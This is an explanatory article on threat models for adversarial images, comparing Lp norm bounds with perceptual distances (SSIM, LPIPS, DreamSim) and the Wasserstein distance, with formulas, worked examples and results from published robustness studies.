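# Perceptual and Wasserstein distances as threat models for adversarial images

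## Threat models and the limits of Lp bounds

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "truck". An adversarial image, or adversarial example, is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, though a person would still label it correctly. Computer scientists have studied these images since about 2013, partly out of concern for security (an altered road sign, a face that a camera misidentifies) and partly because the errors are odd for an otherwise accurate program.

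Research on classifiers that withstand such changes needs a rule for how large a change still counts as slight. The usual rule combines the differences between pixel values into a single number, an Lp norm, and limits its size. Researchers began proposing other rules around 2018. Some use distances meant to match human vision: SSIM, a formula that compares local brightness, contrast and structure; LPIPS, which compares the activations inside a neural network; and DreamSim, a 2023 metric that builds on larger pretrained models. Another uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much pixel intensity would have to move, and how far, to turn one image into the other.

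### Attack, defense and test under an Lp bound

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, here between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Call the picture x and the attacker's change δ. A threat model is the set of changes that the attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it as every image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d is some distance and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest distance the attacker may go. The definition leaves d open. In practice d is nearly always one of two norms of the change:

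$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

L2 is the straight-line length of δ. L-infinity is the largest single change. Some older work also uses L0, the number of pixels that differ.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the budgets in common use as 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs. An ordinary image file has 256 levels for each color value, so 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight levels. An L2 budget of 0.5 applies to the image as a whole, so the attacker can move one color value by half its range or all 3,072 values by a little over two levels each.

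The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats one step:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y))\big)$$

The loss L increases as the classifier, with weights θ, does worse on the correct label y. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each color value to raise the loss. The attack moves every value a small distance α in that direction, then applies the projection Π, which returns the nearest image inside the allowed set. Under L-infinity, the projection clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε. Under L2, it shrinks δ to length ε if δ is longer than that, and the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Both projections take very little computation, so an attack can repeat them hundreds of times.

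Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into a single formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the change within the allowed set S that increases the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. Adversarial training approximates this by running PGD on each batch of training images and updating the weights on the results. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take about nine times as much computation. S can be any set. Mądry and colleagues used an L-infinity bound,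 but noted even then that better notions of perceptual similarity were an important direction for later research.

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under a stated attack and budget. This is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, since a better attack may lower it. PGD takes steps of a fixed size, and with the common cross-entropy loss its gradient can round to zero when a network's outputs are very large, so the attack can fail and make a weak network look robust. To address these weaknesses, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that adjust their step size, a third gradient-based attack, and a fourth that uses only the classifier's outputs. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but two cases, and the drop was more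 than ten points for 13 classifiers.

AutoAttack has been the standard Lp test ever since. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, a September 2026 paper, still describes it as the tool behind RobustBench, the field's reference leaderboard. Of the 186 RobustBench models that Bunzel surveyed in July 2026, the best at the CIFAR-10 L-infinity budget has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, against 93.6% on unaltered images. After nine years of work on these small images, the best model still fails on about a quarter of them under attack, which raises the question of whether the bound describes the right problem.

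### Changes that look small and measure large

People hardly notice when an image shifts one pixel to the right, but the Lp distance can be large because Lp norms compare pixels at the same position. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) illustrates this with a six-pixel image. A one-pixel shift changes the pixel values by the maximum possible amount, while fading the whole image toward gray produces only a tiny L-infinity change.

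Geometric and color changes can also push photographs outside the usual Lp bounds. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two CIFAR-10 images after a slight rotation and shift. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83 (about thirty times the usual bound), and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of 1. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) compared every image in the CIFAR-10 test set with a scaled, rotated and shifted copy, and no pair fell within the usual Lp bounds. Darkening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by ten levels out of 255, about 4%, exceeds the L-infinity bound and gives an L2 distance more than four times the usual bound.

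These omissions matter because the changes fool classifiers. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) searched a grid of rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width for the worst combination. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. L-infinity adversarial training helped little, as a CIFAR-10 network trained this way still dropped from 80% to 6%. People do notice a 30-degree tilt. Shifts alone, of at most three pixels, did less damage, leaving the ordinary network at 66% and the adversarially trained one at 59%, but the Lp defense again gave no protection.

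### Changes that measure small and look large

Two pictures can therefore look alike without being close in an Lp norm. Sharif and colleagues tested whether being close in an Lp norm is enough to make them look alike. They recruited 399 people in the United States through an online platform and asked each to assign one of ten labels to each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw ordinary adversarial images, which fooled a network but were not designed to mislead people. A third saw images that were designed to mislead both people and the network, at about the same Lp distance from the originals as the second group's. For handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, a team member made these in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible. For CIFAR-10 photographs, an algorithm reduced the SSIM similarity to the original while keeping the Lp distance within its limit.

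| Norm and size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary attack | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity = 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages are the participants' average accuracy. A majority vote would have misclassified every edited digit, and participants were about as confident in their answers on those digits as on the others. In the L-infinity row, even the ordinary attack lowered their accuracy by 12 points.

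How far this applies to current practice depends on the budgets. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 used today, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about 25 pixel levels, while the standard test allows eight. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that perturbations within smaller thresholds might not fool people.

Bartoldson and colleagues later tested the standard 8/255 budget. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, misclassifying 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 then labeled those images. An image counted as valid if two of the four raters labeled it correctly, or if one human did so with high confidence, and 727 failed even this lenient standard. In 39% of the failures, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network, so the attack had in effect turned the image into a different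 animal or vehicle. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, average human accuracy on the attacked set is 90.46%. A network could therefore get a perfect score on this benchmark only by agreeing with labels that no longer fit some of the images.

Three raters from the team that built the network are a small sample. The images are also unusual because they come from attacks on a highly robust network, and earlier work had found that such attacks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary networks do. That finding suggests that the Lp bound becomes a worse measure as networks become more robust.

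Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argued that training against a poorly chosen bound does harm. They took a digit classifier with a certificate, a proof that no change within the bound alters its answer, covering 87% of test images at an L-infinity budget of 0.4. One of them edited 50 digits by hand within that budget, and on 88% of these at least seven in ten human judges agreed on a new digit. The classifier mostly kept its old answer, as certified, and matched the judges on 12% of the edited images. Networks trained against larger budgets also did worse on these images. A budget of 0.4 is very large, and digits are easier to redraw than photographs, so the size of the effect will not carry over directly. But the same problem arises with any distance that ranks a harmless change as larger than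 a meaningful one, because the defender must then get one of them wrong.

### Imperceptible changes and changes that keep the label

Two images can "look the same" because people cannot tell them apart, or because people would give them the same label. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) distinguish these two senses in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Their perceptual threat model contains only changes that a person cannot perceive. It is the set of images z whose true perceptual distance d\*(x, z) from the original image x is below a visibility threshold, which may vary from image to image. Their unrestricted threat model is much wider and includes any image that people label one way and the classifier another. An adversarial patch, such as a bright sticker in the corner of a photograph of a dog, belongs only to the unrestricted model, because people can see the sticker but still label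 the image a dog. The 30-degree rotations also belong only to the unrestricted model, as do the corruptions that Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues apply to a picture of a rose hip in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. Their noise, motion blur and heavy saturation each have an L-infinity size of 240/255, but the rose hip is still recognizable.

The human studies above asked people for labels, so they provide evidence about the wider notion. Pictures that people label differently must look different, but a change may be obvious even when the labels agree, so the 89% in the L2 row of the table is not evidence that those changes were invisible.

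Perceptual distances aim to detect imperceptible changes rather than capture every change that preserves an image's label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance which always places same-label images closer than different-label ones is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, since one could use it to label any new picture correctly by finding the nearest labeled example. Detecting imperceptible changes is easier because a change that nobody can see cannot alter what people call the picture. However, a defense against all such changes may not protect against stickers or strong blur.

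### What a replacement distance needs

To replace the Lp norms, a distance must agree with human vision, allow efficient search within its bound, and resist manipulation.

Replacing Lp bounds is meant to match human vision better, but a more sophisticated metric does not guarantee this. Sharif and colleagues computed SSIM, a similarity score where 1 means identical, for a few pairs of images. It was 0.36 for a picture of a horse and a slightly rotated and shifted copy, and 0.89 for two pictures of different animals.

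Efficient search matters because robust accuracy means little if the attack cannot find the adversarial images that exist. When Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations and shifts, a 200-step gradient attack left an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at 63% accuracy, while a grid search reduced it to 3%. The grid search was feasible because a rotation and a shift have only three parameters between them. It is infeasible for a distance over all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, and one-line projections are also unavailable for Wasserstein and LPIPS distances. Computing the Wasserstein distance between two images is itself an optimization problem, and the set of images within a given LPIPS distance has an irregular shape, with no simple formula for projecting an image onto it.

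A distance used as a threat model needs to resist manipulation. PGD searches for adversarial images up to whatever limit the distance sets, so it will tend to find images that exploit any flaw in that distance. The flaws of the Lp norms are at least easy to describe. LPIPS and DreamSim are themselves neural networks, and Muthukumar and colleagues point out that all such metrics are open to adversarial attack.

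## How SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim compare two images

SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim each compare summaries of two images rather than their raw pixel values. A change that the summary leaves out uses none of the attacker's budget.

### SSIM

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed SSIM to grade damaged photographs, such as heavily compressed ones. The usual grade was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between matching pixels, which often disagreed with viewers. Wang and colleagues assumed that human vision has adapted to pick out the structure of a scene, which stays the same when the light gets brighter or dimmer. They therefore split the comparison into three terms. For a patch x from one image and the patch z at the same place in the other, these are luminance, contrast and structure:

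$$l = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_z + C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_z^2+C_1} \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_z + C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2+C_2} \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{xz}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_z+C_3}$$

Here μ is a patch's average pixel value and σ is its standard deviation, which measures how far the values spread around that average. The covariance σ_xz is positive when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants keep the fractions stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly uniform. For pixel values between 0 and 1, C₁ is 0.0001, C₂ is 0.0009 and C₃ is half of C₂.

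The luminance term equals 1 when the two averages match and falls as they move apart. The contrast term does the same for the spreads. The structure term is almost exactly the correlation coefficient between the patches, so it can approach −1 when one patch is light wherever the other is dark. Multiplying the three terms and canceling gives the usual formula:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,z) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_z + C_1)(2\sigma_{xz}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_z^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2+C_2)}$$

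Wang and colleagues compute SSIM in an 11 × 11 pixel window that gives the most weight to its center. The window moves across the image one pixel at a time, and the final score is the average over all positions.

If we alter a patch with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 in four ways, each with a root-mean-square size of 0.1, all four alterations have the same L2 norm.

| Change to the patch | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
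|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to every pixel | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Double the contrast around the mean | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Add independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Flatten the patch to uniform gray | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

In the first row, the means are 0.5 and 0.6, so the luminance term is 0.6001/0.6101. In the third row, the noise doubles the variance from 0.01 to 0.02 but leaves the covariance at 0.01 because it is unrelated to the patch, so the product of the contrast and structure terms is 0.0209/0.0309. Wang and colleagues found a similar spread in SSIM scores when they altered a photograph of a boat in five ways with the same mean squared error. A uniform brightness shift scored 0.99, salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white dots) 0.77, and blur 0.71.

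The reason for the gap is easier to see with the formula turned around:

$$1-l = \frac{(\mu_x-\mu_z)^2}{\mu_x^2+\mu_z^2+C_1} \qquad\qquad 1-cs = \frac{\mathrm{var}(x-z)}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2+C_2}$$

Nilsson and Akenine-Möller, in *Understanding SSIM* (2020), give the first expression in square-root form and point out that it is a normalized pixel error. The second follows from similar algebra. SSIM splits squared error into two parts and divides one by a measure of the patches' brightness and the other by a measure of their contrast. The constant and the noise both give a numerator of 0.01, but SSIM divides the constant's by 0.61 and the noise's by 0.031.

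The division also means that noise lowers the score less in busy regions. The same noise gives a score of 0.95 on a strongly textured patch with standard deviation 0.3, and about 0.15 on a smooth patch with standard deviation 0.02. An attacker working under an SSIM bound would therefore put most of the change into grass, fur or gravel. People find noise harder to see there, an effect called contrast masking, which Wang and colleagues cite in support of the formula. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller object that masking describes how one signal hides another within the same picture, whereas SSIM compares two separate pictures.

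Nilsson and Akenine-Möller also found cases where SSIM is plainly wrong. It gives a score of about 0.62 to a black image and one at level 2 out of 255, which people can hardly tell apart. The same two-level step near white scores almost 1. SSIM can also miss color differences, because people usually convert images to grayscale first. They produced pairs of visibly different colors that scored about 0.99.

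Small shifts cause the opposite error, where SSIM scores images that look alike as very different. A checkerboard of single black and white pixels looks flat gray from a normal viewing distance. Shifting it by one pixel inverts it, and the result looks the same, but the SSIM between the two is −0.996. The covariance pairs pixels at the same position, as an Lp norm does, which is why the slightly rotated and shifted horse in Sharif and colleagues' example scored so low.

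### LPIPS

By 2018, researchers training image-generation networks often compared images by their neural network activations instead of their pixels. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested how well this method matched human judgments of similarity and developed it into LPIPS.

The networks they used are convolutional. Such a network passes an image through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a stack of grids called channels. A channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle or, in deeper layers, a texture or part of an object. The channel values at one grid position therefore form a list that describes one region of the picture. LPIPS compares these lists in four steps:

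1. Run both images through the same network and keep the activations of several layers. For AlexNet and VGG, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues kept five layers.
2. At every grid position, divide the list of channel values by its length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract the second image's list from the first's, and multiply each channel's difference by that channel's weight.
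4. Square the results and add them up over the channels. Then average over the positions in each layer, so that layers with large grids do not dominate, and add up the layers.

In symbols, with ŷ for the normalized activations and H and W for the height and width of a layer's grid:

$$d(x,z) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \big\| w_l \odot (\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}(x) - \hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}(z)) \big\|_2^2$$

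The symbol ⊙ means multiplying channel by channel.

Suppose a layer has one position and two channels, with activations (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other. These normalize to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and with both weights at 1 the distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the second image's activations are (6, 8), they also normalize to (0.6, 0.8), and the distance is zero. Normalizing in step 2 therefore keeps the mix of patterns and discards their overall strength. With all weights at 1, each position contributes 2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the two lists of activations, so Zhang and colleagues describe this case as equivalent to cosine distance.

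LPIPS learns its channel weights from human judgments. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, people saw a patch and two distorted versions of it and chose the version closer to the original. LPIPS computes the distance from the original to each version, and a small network turns the two distances into a predicted probability that people choose one version over the other. Training adjusts the channel weights to make these predictions better fit people's choices.

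The lightest variant keeps the image network fixed and trains only the weights on its features, 1,152 of them for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG. Zhang and colleagues reset any negative weight to zero, since a larger difference in some feature should not make two images count as closer. In the AlexNet version, about half of the weights ended at exactly zero, including 80% in the first layer and 28% in the fifth, so the trained metric does not directly compare most of the network's simplest features. Zhang and colleagues also retrained the whole network on the judgments. This fitted the artificial distortions better but carried over less well to the output of real image-processing software, which makes the light version the safer choice.

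#### The version used in robustness research

Laidlaw and colleagues use LPIPS without the learned weights. They had no need to collect a dataset of judgments this way, and Zhang and colleagues had found that the plain activations already agree well with people. For a network with L layers, they put all the normalized activations into one long vector:

$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat{y}^{\,1}(x)}{\sqrt{W_1H_1}},\; \dots,\; \frac{\hat{y}^{\,L}(x)}{\sqrt{W_LH_L}}\right) \qquad\qquad d(x,z) = \|\phi(x)-\phi(z)\|_2$$

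Dividing by the square root of the layer size has the same effect as the averaging in step 4, and the distance is then the ordinary straight-line distance between two vectors. This formula drops the weights and takes a square root that the 2018 formula lacks. A distance of 0.5 here is therefore 0.25 on the 2018 scale, even with all weights set to 1, so numerical budgets from papers that use different versions are not comparable.

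The choice of network also changes the scale. If activations cannot be negative, as is true after the rectifying step in most convolutional networks, each layer adds at most 2 to the squared distance, so the distance over five layers cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2. Laidlaw and colleagues also allow the activations to come from the classifier under attack, in which case the same numerical budget allows a different set of images for each classifier.

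### DreamSim

Zhang and colleagues collected their judgments on patches of 64 × 64 pixels, and LPIPS compares images region by region. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduced a metric designed to also reflect pose, layout and the objects in a scene. It uses three encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector called an embedding. DINO learned from images without labels, CLIP learned to give images and their captions similar embeddings, and OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP.

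All three are vision transformers. In the default version that Fu and colleagues released, each encoder cuts a 224 × 224 image into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and processes all 196 squares together. An embedding can therefore reflect how the parts of a picture relate to one another. DreamSim joins the three embeddings end to end into one vector e(x) and computes the cosine distance:

$$D(x,z) = 1 - \cos\big(e(x), e(z)\big) = 1 - \frac{e(x)\cdot e(z)}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(z)\|}$$

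The distance is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Like step 2 of LPIPS, it ignores the vectors' length, but it uses one vector for the whole image instead of one at every position.

Fu and colleagues then tuned the encoders on about 20,000 trios of synthetic images. Each trio had a reference and two variations, and at least six people had agreed unanimously on which variation was closer. If d₀ and d₁ are the distances from the reference to the two variations, the training loss is

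$$\max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_0 - d_1)\,\bar{y}\big)$$

where ȳ is 1 if people chose the second variation and −1 if they chose the first. Suppose people chose the second, with d₀ = 0.30 and d₁ = 0.28. The order is right, but the gap of 0.02 is less than the required 0.05, so the loss is 0.03 and training pushes the distances further apart. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the trio has no further effect.

Fu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because the encoders are very large and 20,000 trios are few. LoRA keeps the original weights and trains small additional matrices, which here have about 0.67% as many parameters as each model. This worked better than retraining every parameter or training only a small network on top of the embeddings. They also released single-encoder versions that run about three times as fast but agree slightly less with people.

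To see which features determine the score, Fu and colleagues removed parts of the test images and measured how often DreamSim still matched the human choice. Foreground objects mattered more than backgrounds, and removing color, shading or structure reduced agreement more than flipping the reference image. A limit on DreamSim distance may therefore let an attacker change the background more than the main object, though the test measured agreement on trios, not the distances themselves.

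DISTS and PIE-APP are two other learned metrics that appear in robustness work. DISTS applies SSIM-like comparisons to a network's activations and summarizes texture over the whole image, so two different samples of the same grass can count as similar. PIE-APP uses a network trained on people's choices between distorted images to predict how visible an error is.

### Triangle inequality

Researchers call SSIM, LPIPS and DreamSim "perceptual metrics", but the mathematical definition of a metric is stricter. The distance must be the same in both directions, be zero only for identical inputs, and obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. All three measures are symmetric, but they may not meet the other two conditions.

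*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that cosine distance violates the triangle inequality unless one takes its square root. For three embeddings at angles of 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the cosine distance is 0.29 for each 45-degree step and 1 between the first and last embeddings, so the two steps add up to less than the direct distance. The square roots are 0.54, 0.54 and 1, which satisfy the inequality. DreamSim uses cosine distance by default, so it violates the inequality, as does the 2018 form of LPIPS, which is a sum of squares. Laidlaw and colleagues use the square root of LPIPS, which satisfies the inequality because it is a Euclidean distance between feature vectors. 1 − SSIM is not a metric either, although √(1 − l) and √(1 − cs), computed from SSIM's luminance term l and contrast-structure term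 cs, each satisfy the inequality.

Taking the square root doesn't change which images an attacker may use, since d ≤ 0.5 and d² ≤ 0.25 describe the same set. It matters when reasoning about several images at once. With a true metric, no image can be within 0.3 of two pictures that are a distance of 1 apart, but under plain cosine distance, the middle embedding in the example is within 0.3 of both ends. If the ends are a cat and a dog, a defender who wants the label to stay constant within 0.3 of each would have to label the middle image both cat and dog.

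Zhang and colleagues point out that human judgments of similarity may not obey the triangle inequality. A distance that violates it is therefore not necessarily a poor model of vision.

### Different images at distance zero

For grayscale images, SSIM equals 1 only if the two images are identical. Two different color images can still score 1 if they convert to the same grayscale image.

Some different images must have the same DreamSim embedding. A 224 × 224 color image has 150,528 values, while the joined embedding has at most a few thousand, and no continuous function can map the larger space into the smaller one without giving some different inputs the same output.

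LPIPS keeps far more numbers, but it loses information in other ways, including through normalization. In a network that has only convolutions, rectifying steps and pooling, with no added constants, dimming the whole image by half would halve every activation. Every normalized list would stay the same, so the LPIPS distance would be exactly zero. Real networks add constants, so in practice dimming changes the distance somewhat.

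The rectifying step also discards information by replacing every negative response with zero, so a pixel change that only makes a negative response slightly more or less negative has no effect on later layers. If the first layer has fewer positive responses than the image has pixel values, the image can change slightly in some directions without altering any positive response. Every deeper layer then receives the same input, and the distance stays at zero. The learned weights can make the distance insensitive to more changes because they remove many channels from the sum, although an ignored channel still feeds the deeper layers and may affect the distance there.

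The rooted LPIPS distance is therefore a pseudometric, which meets the other conditions for a metric but can be zero for two different images. This would be harmless if people couldn't see the difference between those images, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

### The shape of the allowed set

A set of images is convex if blending any two of its members, pixel by pixel, always gives another member. The sets allowed by L2 and L-infinity bounds are convex, so the nearest allowed image to any point is unique.

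The LPIPS bound is a ball in activation space, but the attacker changes pixels, and the network that maps pixels to activations is not linear. A toy network shows how an image halfway between two allowed images can fall outside the bound. It has one grid position and two channels. The first channel always outputs 1, and the second outputs the strength of an edge regardless of which side is lighter. Image A is white on the left and black on the right, and image B is its mirror image. Both give activations (1, 1), so their LPIPS distance is zero. An equal blend of A and B is flat gray, with activations (1, 0), and its rooted distance from A is 0.77. A budget of 0.5 around A therefore allows A and B but excludes the gray image. Real networks have channels that distinguish A from B, but they also have many channels that combine patterns in this nonlinear way.

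Projection is difficult for the same reason. Halving a pixel change δ halves its L2 length but does not change its LPIPS distance by a fixed factor. Finding the nearest allowed image means solving an equation that contains the entire network, and a set that is not convex may contain several images that are each closer to the starting image than their neighbours are. Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the projection with a technique based on Newton's method, which uses a function's local slope to estimate where it reaches a target value.

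For SSIM, a limit on 1 − l or on 1 − cs within one window gives a convex set, because each condition rearranges into a quadratic that curves upward. The full score multiplies the two terms and averages the products over thousands of overlapping windows, and neither step preserves convexity in general.

All three measures have gradients, which a search can follow to raise or lower the score. Wang and colleagues did this with SSIM in 2004. They added noise to the boat photograph, which lowered its SSIM to 0.30, then changed the image step by step while holding the mean squared error at 2,500, a typical change of 50 levels per pixel. They reached an SSIM of 0.93 by following the gradient upward, with the boat's structure well preserved, and −0.54 by following it downward, with the contrast reversed in places.

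## The Wasserstein distance as a bound on image changes

The Wasserstein distance compares pixel values without a neural network or statistical summary, but unlike an Lp norm, it depends on where the pixels are. It treats each pixel of a grayscale image as a pile whose height is the pixel's brightness. The distance between two images is the least work needed to turn one into the other by moving intensity between piles, where the work depends on how much intensity moves and how far. Computer scientists also call it the earth mover's distance, and they used it to compare images long before Wong and colleagues proposed it as a threat model in 2019.

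### Transport plans and costs

Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, define the distance for two images x and z whose pixel values add up to the same total:

$$W(x,z) = \min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\, C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = x_i, \qquad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = z_j$$

Each entry Π_ij of the transport plan Π is the amount of intensity that moves from pixel i to pixel j. The cost matrix C gives the cost of moving one unit of intensity between each pair of pixels, usually the straight-line distance between them. This distance is 0 for intensity that stays in place, 1 for a move to a horizontal or vertical neighbor, and about 1.41 for a move to a diagonal neighbor. Each row of Π must add up to the original pixel's value, so that all of its intensity is accounted for, and each column must add up to the new pixel's value.

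Take an image of two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.4, and change the values to 0.4 and 0.6. The cheapest plan is:

| | To pixel 1 | To pixel 2 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From pixel 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| From pixel 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Column total | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

Only 0.2 of the intensity moves, and it moves one pixel, so the cost is 0.2. A plan that swaps the two piles also produces the new image, but it moves all the intensity and costs 1. The formula takes the minimum cost over all plans, so the distance is 0.2.

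In a color image, intensity moves only within its own channel, so red intensity can move to another pixel but cannot become green. The row and column constraints keep each channel's total fixed, so an attacker who obeys them cannot change the overall tint of the picture.

With this cost matrix, the Wasserstein distance is a true metric, and the set of images within a given distance is convex, unlike the set that LPIPS allows. If one plan turns x into z₁ and another turns x into z₂, both within the budget, then the average of the two plans turns x into the average of z₁ and z₂ at the average of the two costs, which is also within the budget.

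### Eleven pixels in a row

Suppose an image is a row of 11 pixels with all its intensity, 1 unit, in the first pixel. One change moves all the intensity one pixel to the right. Another leaves half the intensity in the first pixel and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining ten, 0.05 units in each.

| Change | L2 | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 1.41 | 1 |
| Spread half over the other ten | 0.52 | 2.75 |

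The shift changes two pixels by 1 each, so its L2 distance is √2. The spread changes one pixel by 0.5 and ten by 0.05, so its L2 distance is √0.275. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the shift, which moves 1 unit by one place, and 2.75 for the spread, which moves 0.05 units by each distance from one to ten places (0.05 × 55). The two distances therefore rank the changes in opposite order.

For a single row of pixels, the distance can be computed without searching for a plan. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Wasserstein Smoothing*, add up the intensity from the left in each image, take the difference between the two running totals at every pixel, and sum the absolute differences. For the spread, the differences are 0.5, 0.45, 0.4 and so on down to 0.05, which also add up to 2.75. Two-dimensional images have no equally simple formula.

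If the bright pixel moves five places instead of one, the L2 distance stays at 1.41, because the old and new positions do not overlap in either case. The Wasserstein distance increases from 1 to 5.

### What a radius allows

Wong and colleagues scale each image so that its pixel intensities sum to 1. With a radius of 0.1, the attacker can move 10% of the intensity by one pixel, 5% by two pixels or 1% by ten.

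Shifting a whole grayscale image by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 1, as long as nothing leaves the frame. The distance can't be smaller because the image's center of intensity moves by one pixel, so the average unit of intensity must travel at least that far. A bound of 0.1 therefore excludes the one-pixel shift that Wong and colleagues used to motivate the distance. The closest it allows is a blend of 90% of the original with 10% of the shifted copy, which amounts to a shift of a tenth of a pixel.

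The budget allows changes that are large by Lp standards. For a handwritten digit whose pixel values add up to 100, a radius of 0.1 lets 10 units of intensity move by one pixel, so ten fully white pixels at the edge of a stroke could each pass all their intensity to a black neighbor. The L-infinity change is then 1, the largest possible, and the L2 change is √20, or about 4.5. A CIFAR-10 photograph with an average value of 0.5 has a total intensity of 1,536, so even a radius of 0.005 allows 7.7 units to move by one pixel. An attacker could move half a unit from each of 15 color values to a neighbor, for an L2 change of about 2.7, more than five times the usual L2 bound.

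A Wasserstein budget also limits the L1 norm of the change, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. Each unit of intensity that moves lowers one pixel, raises another and travels at least one pixel, so on scaled images the L1 change is at most twice the Wasserstein distance, a bound that Levine and Feizi also use. The Wasserstein budget therefore acts like an L1 budget in which longer moves use up more of the budget. Both allow large changes to a few pixels, but the Wasserstein budget allows them only where there is enough intensity nearby to supply them.

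Bounding the Wasserstein distance also does not guarantee that an image keeps its meaning. In the thesis *Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, which extends the work with Wang and Yu, Wu (2020) shows examples at large budgets that seem to depict something else, and notes that this can happen under any threat model.

### The brightness flaw and its correction

Scaling every image so that its pixels sum to 1 discards its brightness. Hu, Salman and colleagues (*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses*, 2020) showed that this leaves the first definition of the threat model open to a trivial attack. They divided every pixel of the MNIST test images by 30. After scaling, the dimmed digits are identical to the originals, so the Wasserstein distance between them is zero. Yet the network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks misclassified 86% of the dimmed digits.

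A white stroke dimmed to a thirtieth of its brightness has a value of about 8 out of 255, which is nearly black, so the errors are not very surprising. The problem is that the definition counts an almost invisible digit as unchanged. The normalization step in LPIPS has a similar effect, though the constants in real networks limit it.

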